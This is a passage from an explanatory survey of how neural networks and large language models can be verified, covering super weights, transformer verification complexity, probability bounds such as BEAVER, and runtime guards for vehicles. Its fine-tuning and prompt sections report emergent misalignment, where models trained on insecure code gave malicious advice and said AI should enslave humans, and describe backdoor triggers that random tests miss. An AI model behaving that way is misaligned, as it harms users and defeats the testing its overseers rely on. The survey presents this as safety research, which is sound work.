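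Some written networks are sensitive to far smaller changes. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write networks that play 20 unpublished games. Adding random noise one ten-millionth the size of the typical weight in each layer cut the success rate on new levels from 51% to 31%, and noise of one ten-thousandth cut it to 5%. Most of the damage from the smallest noise came from weights that should have been exactly zero. But when Lehmann asked for weights that tolerate noise, two of three models produced networks that kept most of their success with noise of one thousandth. The extreme fragility therefore came from how the models wrote the weights and is not inherent to neural networks.

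### Training the same architectures

For ten of the tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architecture on examples, after tuning the training settings. On the card checksum, the trained networks were right 49.3% to 51.0% of the time after 10 million examples, on a test where guessing scores 50%.

Training probably fails because it works by small improvements, and learning part of the rule brings no improvement. If the digits are random, knowing any 15 of the 16 doesn't help you predict whether the number is valid, so a network that has learned part of the rule does no better than one that has learned none of it. The researchers proved a related theorem about a whole family of such checksums. As the numbers get longer, the direction in which training moves the weights depends exponentially less on which checksum produced the labels. The theorem doesn't cover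 training on a single fixed checksum, so it is consistent with the failure but doesn't prove that it was inevitable.

When the task was to decide whether a filled Sudoku grid is valid, however, every training run scored 100% on 12,000 test grids. The researchers had expected at least one run to fail, and they withdrew an earlier claim that training can't find this rule.

The Sudoku result separates the two suspects best. The written network has 243 hidden units, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Each unit computes

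relu(1 − the number of times the digit appears)

which is 1 if the digit is missing and 0 otherwise. Nine cells that contain all nine digits must contain each of them once, so a filled grid is valid exactly when all 243 units return 0. The proof compares each weight with this pattern and covers all 9⁸¹ grids in less than a second. A trained network with the same architecture may compute exactly the same function, but its weights need not follow this pattern or any other that a person could name. Nobody has proved it correct, and 12,000 tests are a tiny fraction of 9⁸¹.

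Training also failed outside the range of its examples. Networks trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 were right on at most 15.4% of dates in other centuries, compared with 14.3% for guessing. This is partly because some inputs, such as those marking the 1600s, were always zero during training, so training couldn't adjust the weights attached to them. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the language model is given the rule while the trained network is given only examples of it.

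### Learned circuits that can be proved

Training can preserve the structure needed to prove a network equal to a full specification. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) gives such proofs for small circuits that learn relations in families and graphs. For example, one circuit learned to tell whether a person has a father. Hara and Watanabe calculated limits on its output for every possible family and found that it always lies near −8.4 for someone without a father and near 15.4 for someone with one, so its sign is always right.

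Training found a circuit that could be proved correct in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks. Proved circuits were also reused as parts of later ones. A circuit for "reachable within six edges" combined earlier circuits for two and four edges, and its proof relied on what had already been proved about those parts. This is a compositional proof about a learned system, which nobody has managed for an ordinary trained classifier.

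This was possible because each circuit had at most 12 hidden units, training removed unnecessary connections, and thresholds forced the values passed between steps to be −1 or 1, which removed small errors at each step, as in a digital circuit. A checker with access to the target formula also accepted or rejected circuits during training. Even so, for the relation "sister", six of the ten attempts made no errors in testing, but only one led to a proof. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, so they don't cover rounding.

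Some neural networks, including some trained ones, can therefore be verified. Ordinary trained networks are hard to verify because their weights encode no structure that anyone can state briefly.

### Why these proofs were cheap

Each of the 12 proofs took about a minute or less on an ordinary processor, although verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. These are some of them:

| Task | Inputs covered | What the computer checked | Time |
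|---|---|---|---|
| Card checksum | 10¹⁶ strings | 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Packet routing | 2³² addresses | 2²⁰ patterns of the bits that matter | 23 s |
| Sudoku validity | 9⁸¹ filled grids | every weight, against a pattern | under 1 s |
| Finding genes | DNA of any length | 3 states and the steps between them | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | graphs of any size | 17 million pairs of numbers | 2 s |

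The weights are mostly small whole numbers or simple binary fractions, which makes it easy to rule out rounding errors. Lehmann found the same pattern in networks that language models designed for games, where 93% of the weights were exactly zero and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann concluded that such networks are programs written as networks.

Whole-number weights also mean that many inputs lead to identical hidden values. In a trained network, almost every input would produce slightly different values, and the checksum's 145 states would become too many to count. Because each network has an author, the researchers also knew what to look for. They could write a one-line contract stating what the hidden layer of the Sudoku network does, whereas nobody can write one for a layer of an image classifier.

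Researchers had put programs into weights long before language models could. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small formal language, into transformer weights. One example calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". A ReLU layer marks every "x" with a 1, and an attention layer averages the marks. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that the layers share, so each layer has a known function and can't overwrite another's results.

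In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) added loops and studied why training sometimes fails to find an algorithm that the architecture can express. Their compiled networks match the original programs only up to numerical approximation. Attention gives every item some positive weight, so in real arithmetic it can come very close to selecting a single item but can't do so exactly. The float32 condition doesn't cover the exponentials that attention uses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers.

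A language model can write a network from a plain-language description, whereas a compiler needs a formal program. But the model may misinterpret the task or miscalculate a constant, so every network it writes needs its own proof. Repairing a network afterwards is also risky. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, found that models still lack the precision to fix a fault without damaging something else.

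### Specifying results instead of outputs

Exactness requires a right answer for every input. Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used a looser kind of specification, which states what has to happen in the end and leaves the individual decisions open. (Dennis Gross is not the Gross of the compact proofs.)

In one of the tasks, a network steers a taxi around a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi has to complete two jobs and, until then, must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. A language model writes the network's weights. A program called a model checker then works through every situation the taxi can reach and computes the probability that the network meets the requirement. The final network met it with probability 1 in all six runs.

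In one of these runs, the first network chose a best action in only 37.9% of all situations but still met the requirement, because its mistakes were in situations that didn't affect it. The language model then received a list of these mistakes and rewrote the weights, which raised the share to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. After the model checker reported this, the language model repaired the weights in one attempt. A high average over situations, like a high pass rate on tests, can hide a single error that makes the network fail the requirement.

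The result depends on the description of the taxi's world being correct. The largest such world had 16,496 situations. Gross also took six networks written for two jobs and checked them on a version of the task with three jobs. Four completed all three, but the other two never did.

### Outside the specification

The exact networks also give wrong answers without warning on inputs outside their domain. The day-of-week network returns a weekday for a date that doesn't exist, and the shortest-path network outputs 4,096 for every longer distance. The surrounding program can catch many of these cases with simple checks, such as treating an output of 4,096 as a warning. These checks don't help if the specification is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that one can certify a network for an outdated tax schedule as easily as for the current one.

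All of this requires a specification precise enough for a proof, and anyone who has one can usually write an ordinary program instead. In Lehmann's games, the four strongest models wrote Python programs that succeeded on 97% to 100% of attempts at new levels. The best model's networks succeeded on 56% in a fixed architecture and 90% in architectures of its own design, and took longer to run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that a program is simpler for a standalone rule, but see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks or where a larger model has to combine exact parts with learned ones.

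## Large language models: what a small change does and what can be proved

Unlike the networks that Claude wrote, a large language model has no exact specification and no weights chosen to meet one. It is a trained transformer, usually with billions of weights, that takes a text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If Dijkstra's argument applies to large language models, a tiny change could alter everything the model does. How far it applies depends on whether one changes the weights, the training data or the prompt (the text the model is given).

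### One weight among billions

Most weights hardly matter individually. Engineers routinely round them to save memory, and the model works almost as well. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could remove 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, were the first to report a drastic exception. They set a single weight of Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, to zero. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than this one, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. Given "Summer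 is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word. With the single weight zeroed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight and found at most six in any model they examined. The one in Llama-7B is in an early layer, where it produces a huge value that all later layers receive, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight makes the model give far too much probability to punctuation and to words such as "the". Restoring only the huge value recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also matter in other ways. Later layers depend on this value much as the functions of seL4 depend on the pointers in the scheduler's queues, but nobody designed or documented this dependence.

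Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models. For five of them they used super weights that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models broke down. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
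| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to compute | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to compute | 80.8% | 25.1% |

A perplexity of 47,951 is about what a model would get by treating 48,000 tokens as equally likely. OLMo-7B could no longer write sensible text, but it still chose the correct multiple-choice answer surprisingly often.

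Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the other five models, saw no effect, and conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest. Those five models may have super weights that nobody has looked for in the right way.

Something similar happens with larger parts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of particular experts sharply lowers the quality of the output.

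All of this is consistent with continuity. When Yu and colleagues made super weights slightly larger, the models improved a little. Setting a weight to zero is a small change only in that it affects one number among billions. Flipping a bit also affects only one number, but can alter it slightly or enormously. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping one particular bit reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, while random flips had little effect.

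Rounding shows how much the effect of a change depends on which weight is changed. With 4 bits per weight, a computer can store 16 different values. Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1, except for one at 1.5. If the 16 values cover the range up to 1.5, they are about 0.11 apart, which is too coarse for the ordinary weights. Cutting the outlier down to 0.1 reduces the gaps to about 0.013. Yu and colleagues found that this crude method works well even for large blocks, as long as one then restores the super weight to its original value.

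Language models tolerate far more damage on average than the mutated programs, about a third of which still passed their tests after a single edit. But the standard for models is lower. A correct mutant of bubble sort still sorts every list, whereas a model that has lost 7,000 weights scores about the same but answers some questions differently. For both programs and models, the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect.

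### A few thousand training examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. In one example, the code copies a file as requested but also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on other subjects and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

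In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. A sentence or two in each request therefore determined whether the model became broadly misaligned, even though the code it learned to write was the same.

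The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions were chosen because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described an armed attack.

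Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both training runs. Three others did so in only one run, though the two runs differed only in their random seed. Chance events during training can therefore determine the result, much as disturbing one weight early in training led to a different solution in the experiment by Kwok and colleagues. The result also depends on the kind of training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, but training on bad medical advice made about 42% of its answers misaligned.

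Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still no worse than its counterpart, but then it deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping in time preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues, who followed a smaller model through training, had doubted that early stopping would work because the model's coding kept improving after misalignment had begun. The two findings are compatible, since misalignment may increase greatly while a model learns the last few percent of a skill. But finding "no significant difference" on a set of test sentences is weak evidence that a model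 is safe.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. To rule out that the test questions provoked the behaviour, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and those models scored close to zero.

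There are three rival explanations for the effect. The first is that the model already contains something like a villain's persona, which fine-tuning strengthens. Several groups have found directions in a model's internal values that correspond to such a persona and can be strengthened or weakened. The second is that the model learns from the intent the examples imply, which fits the control experiment in which the user asked for insecure code. The third is that the training process itself causes the effect. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

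Researchers have since studied whether the effect is predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal values for a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares how the original model represents the data and examines whether this makes the broad effect less unexpected. If this approach works, it would be a step towards the useful measure of distance that Dijkstra thought computing would never have. Insecure code and advice to poison someone may be close together inside the model, even though they look unrelated to us. So far, though, predictions based on this closeness contain errors, so they don't amount to a proof.

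In principle, one could try to prove that altering some of the training data cannot change a model's behaviour much. Sosnin and colleagues did this for small networks by tracking an interval of possible values for every weight throughout training. A language model would need billions of intervals, and the proof would have to cover every network within them. Super weights suggest how difficult that would be, because if the interval for one of them includes zero, the proof has to cover a model that writes gibberish.

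### One word of the prompt

A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. The rest of the calculation is continuous in these numbers, but a user can't make arbitrarily small changes to them by editing the prompt. Replacing "approve" with "reject" swaps one embedding for another, and the points in between don't correspond to any text. A proof that the model is robust within some distance of a prompt's embeddings covers another prompt only if that prompt's embeddings are within that distance.

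Betley and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-4o gave a significantly larger share of misaligned answers when the instructions added "Answer with a JSON" (a common data format) or asked for the answer as Python code. The Python format raised the share in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions, so a tester who asked only those questions would have passed them. The researchers concluded that misalignment is stronger when the required format resembles the training examples.

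Researchers can also produce a much sharper jump in behavior on purpose. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a particular trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. Random tests miss such a trigger just as they miss a narrow spike in a network's output.

A single word should sometimes change a model's answer. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" should lead to different advice. A model whose answers never changed abruptly with the wording would be useless, just as a collision-avoidance system has to switch from one piece of advice to another somewhere. Ideally, one would prove that the answer changes only where it should, which requires specifying where it should.

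This is also the main objection to limiting a language model's Lipschitz constant. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue that such a limit applies to distances between embeddings, not between texts, and that multiplying the limits for separate layers gives a far too pessimistic bound. They add that the limit interferes with attention, which must react strongly to differences between tokens because it often has to pick out one relevant token and ignore the rest.

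*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a transformer with 145 million weights whose Lipschitz constant provably stayed below 10. The model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When the researchers relaxed the limit until their model matched the ordinary one's accuracy, the provable bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee, although the true constant may be much smaller, as it was for the 20 copies of f.

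### Too many prompts to try

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different prompts of ten tokens. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long. As Agarwal and colleagues note, any method that only runs the model must try every prompt in the worst case, because a hidden trigger word may appear in the one prompt it skips.

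A verifier therefore has to use the weights, as bound propagation does. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard this is in general. For simplicity, they considered transformers that accept or reject a text instead of continuing it, and asked whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. Many safety questions have this form. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a permitted value means showing that it accepts no text that breaks this rule.

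If texts can be of any length and the network calculates with unlimited precision, no algorithm can determine for every transformer whether there is a text it accepts. Sälzer and colleagues proved this with a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles have to match. The text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer uses attention to find each tile's neighbours and check that they match. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a transformer accepts any text could therefore determine whether each puzzle has a solution, which is known to be impossible.

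Real models have neither unlimited precision nor unlimited prompts, and either restriction makes the question decidable:

| Restriction | How hard the question is |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with the size of the problem growing in proportion to n | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with only the digits of n counting towards the size | NEXPTIME-complete |
| A fixed number of bits for every value, any length of text | decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |

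The NP-complete version is the closest to practice, and in it, verifying transformers is in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. If a bad prompt of the permitted length exists, that prompt is short evidence that anyone can check by running the model on it. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for NEXPTIME-complete problems, but they only suspect this for NP-complete ones.

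Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, identified the source of the difficulty in a related model, where each position attends to exactly one other. A small transformer can check that a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in order, and reject anything else. With N-digit numbers, the shortest text it accepts has 2ᴺ entries. A cleverer encoding lets the transformer count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, a 309-digit number when N = 10. A verifier that searched for the shortest accepted text would never reach it in practice. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is complete for the complexity class EXPSPACE, which contains NEXPTIME. Deciding whether two such transformers always agree is equally hard.

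These theorems rule out a method that is fast, sound and complete for every transformer. But an engineer needs to know about only one transformer, as CSER said of the undecidability argument. The texts in the last construction are also far longer than any deployed model can read. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the theorems don't affect incomplete methods, which may return no answer.

### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

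Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a text one token at a time. Each token moves it from state to state with certain weights. The automaton computes a text's value by multiplying the weights along each possible path through the states and adding up the products. Standard algorithms can check whether two such automata are equivalent or combine them with a specification, so a good translation would allow decades of theory to be applied to transformers.

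The first step rewrites attention so that it, too, reads one token at a time. Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' values, in which a token with score s has weight eˢ. A program can compute this by keeping a running average and a running total of the weights. If the total so far is 3 and the next token has weight 1, the new average is three quarters of the old average plus a quarter of the new token's value.

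The printed version of this step mistakenly divides by the total at the end, although the running average already includes that division. For two tokens, each with score 0 and value 1, it returns ½, while attention returns 1. Removing the final division fixes this. A more serious limitation is that the scores depend on the last token of the text, which the procedure must have from the start. With a single layer, one could run a separate copy for each possible last token. This doesn't work in deeper layers, where the scores depend on the whole text, and the paper's construction covers only one layer.

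The second step finds the automaton. We can imagine a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each entry is the network's output on the two joined together. An automaton with r states can compute the output exactly if and only if r rows are enough to produce all the others by adding multiples of them. For example, if the output is the number of times the letter x appears, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending, and two rows are enough.

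However, no finite number of rows is enough if the output is the proportion of letters that are x. The compiler Tracr built this function from a single attention layer, so even a very simple transformer can have no exact equivalent among weighted automata. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit the length of the text and accept an approximation. But if beginnings and endings can have up to two tokens each, a vocabulary of 50,000 already gives 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The researchers acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with length and that they haven't run the method on a real transformer. Work by Bergsträßer and colleagues suggests that the obstacle is fundamental, at least for exact translation into ordinary automata, which can need doubly exponentially more space than the transformer.

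Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test for models whose weights are secret. It samples many outputs from the model and checks whether their distribution is close to that of a known automaton. For outputs of up to ten tokens, it would need about 10⁴⁵ samples. According to their theorem, the test accepts every distribution closer than ε and rejects every one further away. No finite sample can do this for distributions very near the borderline, so a usable version needs a gap between the thresholds for acceptance and rejection. Even then, closeness would be a weak guarantee of safety. If the total difference between the two distributions is 0.01, up to 0.5% of the model's outputs can still be ones that the automaton never produces.

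### Proofs about a single prompt

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which presents a tighter bound on attention, observes that methods for full-size language models certify something other than the network's worst case, such as a filter around the model or its average behaviour on a distribution of prompts. The largest transformers that anyone appears to have proved anything about have 70 billion weights, and each proof covers only one prompt.

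*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt passes a given check. The check can be any program that reads the finished answer and returns yes or no, such as one that searches for private e-mail addresses. The model returns the exact probability of each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of any whole answer. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and sorts the finished ones into passes and failures.

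Suppose that at some point the answers that pass have a total probability of 0.65, those that fail have 0.15, and the unfinished ones have the remaining 0.20. The probability of passing must then be between 0.65 and 0.85. If the engineers require 0.9, they can stop because the prompt is certainly too risky, whereas if they require only 0.6, it is certainly acceptable. The limits are sound at every step and tighten as the tree grows. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order of exploration can resolve all answers above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the network.

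BEAVER was used to check five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same amount of computation, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sound method based on random sampling did. The paper also compares BEAVER with a method by Nazeri and colleagues, which gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output and so can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

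BEAVER can in principle prove either safety or risk, but proving safety is much harder for long answers. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. A verifier would have to complete an enormous number of such answers before their total probability came near 0.9. Proving risk can be quicker, because once an unfinished answer contains a private address, all its continuations contain it too and can be counted as failures at once. An answer that begins harmlessly can still fail later, so its continuations can't all be counted as safe.

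BEAVER runs the model on one piece of text after another and adds up the results, so it also reveals nothing about how the network works. A language model's answer to a prompt is partly random, so a single run doesn't fully test even one prompt. BEAVER completes that test, which is a real improvement on sampling, but a proof about one prompt doesn't carry over to the same question in different words.

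### Statistical certificates

Testing a random sample of prompts can bound how often a model fails on the distribution they were drawn from. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain no failures less than one time in 20. As with randomized smoothing, the bound does not depend on the size of the model.

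Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with their bounds. They drew hostile system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) from a fixed distribution and used BEAVER to decide which ones made the model risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the distribution was risky for every model and task. BEAVER removes the uncertainty that would come from sampling the model's answers, leaving only the uncertainty from sampling the prompts.

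Such a certificate holds only for the distribution from which the prompts came. Users change what they ask, and attackers look for the prompts a tester is least likely to draw. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger word would pass with an excellent score. Even without an attacker, a failure rate of 0.03% would allow 300,000 failures in a billion prompts, which is negligible if the failures are spelling mistakes but serious if they are instructions for making a weapon.

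### Properties without a specification

BEAVER's checks only approximate what people care about. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check. A list of forbidden words, for example, misses a politely worded threat and rejects a history lesson that contains one of the words. Another language model can serve as the check if it always gives the same verdict on the same text, but the guarantee then covers only that model's verdicts. Domingues and colleagues used two models as judges and report that changing the judge or the threshold can shift the measured rate of misalignment considerably.

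Some properties of a model's output have exact specifications, such as being valid JSON or containing no e-mail address from a given list. The correctness of a formal proof is another, and a proof checker can decide whether a proof the model has written meets it.

Honesty is much further from having a definition that a program can check. A false answer is dishonest only if the model in some sense knows better. Two models may give the same wrong date for a battle, one because it learned the wrong date and the other because it is deceiving the user. A check based only on the answer must produce the same result for both, so no check of the kind BEAVER accepts can define honesty. Domingues and colleagues score deception by comparing answers with a reference, which works for questions with known answers but measures truth more directly than honesty.

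A specification of honesty would have to mention what the model believes, and nobody can yet say exactly which of its internal values constitute a belief. Wadhwa and colleagues come closest to such a specification, by studying models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They bound the probability that the answer passes a check, given the preceding reasoning, and find that answers follow the reasoning much more faithfully for some tasks and models than for others. This does not establish honesty, because an answer can follow from reasoning that was written to mislead.

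## Systems with a network inside: contracts, guards and proposals for provably safe AI

An ordinary program usually prepares a neural network's input and decides what to do with its output. Engineers may be able to prove things about that program even if they can prove almost nothing about the network. On seL4, 40 unverified programs could not touch the log file, and the proof would have been the same if one of them had been a neural network.

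*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an in-flight test of such isolation. In 2017, rogue camera software attacked the mission computer of a self-flying helicopter, and seL4 kept the attack from reaching anything the helicopter needed to fly safely. But isolation only helps with parts that don't need to affect the result. If a neural network steers the helicopter, its output has to reach the controls, so engineers need another way to limit the harm it can do.

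### Contracts on a network's output

Suppose a network chooses a vehicle's acceleration, in metres per second squared, and the surrounding program limits its answer:

`a = max(-5, min(2, network(x)))`

Whatever the weights are, a lies between −5 and 2. The program enforces this contract every time it runs, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. However, a fixed limit like this guarantees little, because it doesn't stop the network from accelerating towards a wall.

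Stronger contracts depend on the situation, and someone has to prove that the network meets them. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues did this for a C program that moves a vehicle across a grid and calls a network to get the acceleration at each step. The vehicle must reach a goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle. If the analysis assumes the network may return anything, it has to allow for the vehicle driving straight into an obstacle, so it can't prove much. An analysis of the network alone has to allow for positions and speeds that the vehicle never reaches.

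Christakis and colleagues therefore made two analysers exchange results. One works out which positions and speeds are possible when the program calls the network. The other bounds the network's outputs for those inputs and passes the bounds back. On one map, the combined analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from most starting squares, even if the program sometimes ignores the network's output and leaves the speed unchanged.

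The form of the contract affects whether the proofs succeed. If the network can return only move 1 or move 7, an analyser that stores intervals has to record "1 to 7", which adds five moves the network never makes. These extra moves made the proofs fail, so the researchers used a format that can store separate pieces.

These bounds come from one particular network, so retraining it means computing them again. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes how to keep the rest of the proof, by dividing it into three statements:

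1. This network has a certain property, stated in terms of the numbers that go in and come out.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the code that translates between those numbers and things such as speeds and switches, meets a certain contract.
3. If any component meets that contract, the whole program meets its specification.

Only statement 1 mentions the actual network, so after retraining, an engineer reruns the verifier on that statement and keeps the proofs of the other two. The seL4 developers could reuse proofs in much the same way after changing a function.

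Statement 2 is often the hard one, because the specification is about the world while the verifier works with lists of numbers. The paper calls this the embedding gap. Suppose an input x is 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it isn't. Verifiers work best with continuous ranges, so engineers usually enter 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at x = 0.4, a value the input never takes. Treating the two values as separate cases avoids this, but ten such inputs make 1,024 cases. The gap is much wider with a camera, because nobody knows how to translate "a pedestrian is less than 30 metres ahead" into a set of pixel values.

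### A guard that can stop the vehicle

The simplex architecture avoids proving anything about the network. A complex controller operates the vehicle. A simple one checks whether the vehicle is still within safe limits and, if it isn't, takes over regardless of why the complex controller failed. As Klein explained to Muehlhauser, the simple controller of an aircraft might then fly home or land in a free spot.

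For example, suppose a network drives a vehicle towards a stationary obstacle. The engine can accelerate the vehicle by at most 2 m/s², and the brakes always slow it by at least 5 m/s². Every half second, the guard measures the speed v and the distance d to the obstacle, and either leaves the network in control or brakes. For simplicity, assume that the measurements are exact and the brakes work at once.

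From a speed v, the vehicle needs at most v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. But a guard that waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away may brake too late, because it checks only every half second and the network may be accelerating in between. In the worst case, the vehicle covers another 10.25 metres before the next check and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The guard should therefore leave the network in control at 20 m/s only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. For any speed, the condition is

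d ≥ 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10

The proof that the vehicle never hits the obstacle works like the proof about Dijkstra's loop. Every step preserves the relation d ≥ v²/10, under which the vehicle can still stop in time. If the guard leaves the network in control, the condition ensures that the relation still holds at the next check, whatever the network does. If the guard brakes, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so the relation holds then too. The relation therefore holds at every check if it holds at the start.

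This proof does not use the network's weights, so it also holds for a network with random weights, a retrained network, or a network trained to crash the vehicle.

The proof does depend on how strongly the vehicle can brake. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow it by only 4 m/s². With the obstacle 55 metres away, the guard leaves the network in control at 20 m/s. Half a second later, the vehicle may be doing 21 m/s with 44.75 metres left, but it would need about 55 metres to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h).

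The proof also depends on the measured distance d. If a second network estimates d from camera images, the guard is only as reliable as that network, and the embedding gap returns. Radar is a better source because its errors are easier to describe, though it can also miss objects.

A guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but less so for a car on a motorway. A language model can refuse to answer, which is often safe, but the guard would have to detect which answers are dangerous. A guard can also be too cautious and still meet its specification, for example by never letting the vehicle move.

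### Proving the whole loop

The guard proves nothing about how well the network drives. To prove that the network itself keeps the vehicle safe, one has to follow the loop in which its output changes the vehicle's state and the new state becomes its next input. Verifiers do this with sets:

1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs for every state in the set.
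3. From the equations of motion, bound where those outputs can take the vehicle before the network acts again.
4. Use the result as the new set and repeat.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the property holds. But every round adds some error, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. If each round made the set 10% wider than necessary, the set would be 117 times too wide after 50 rounds. Tools therefore describe the sets with formulas that record how quantities such as speed and distance vary together, or split the starting set into small pieces and follow each one.

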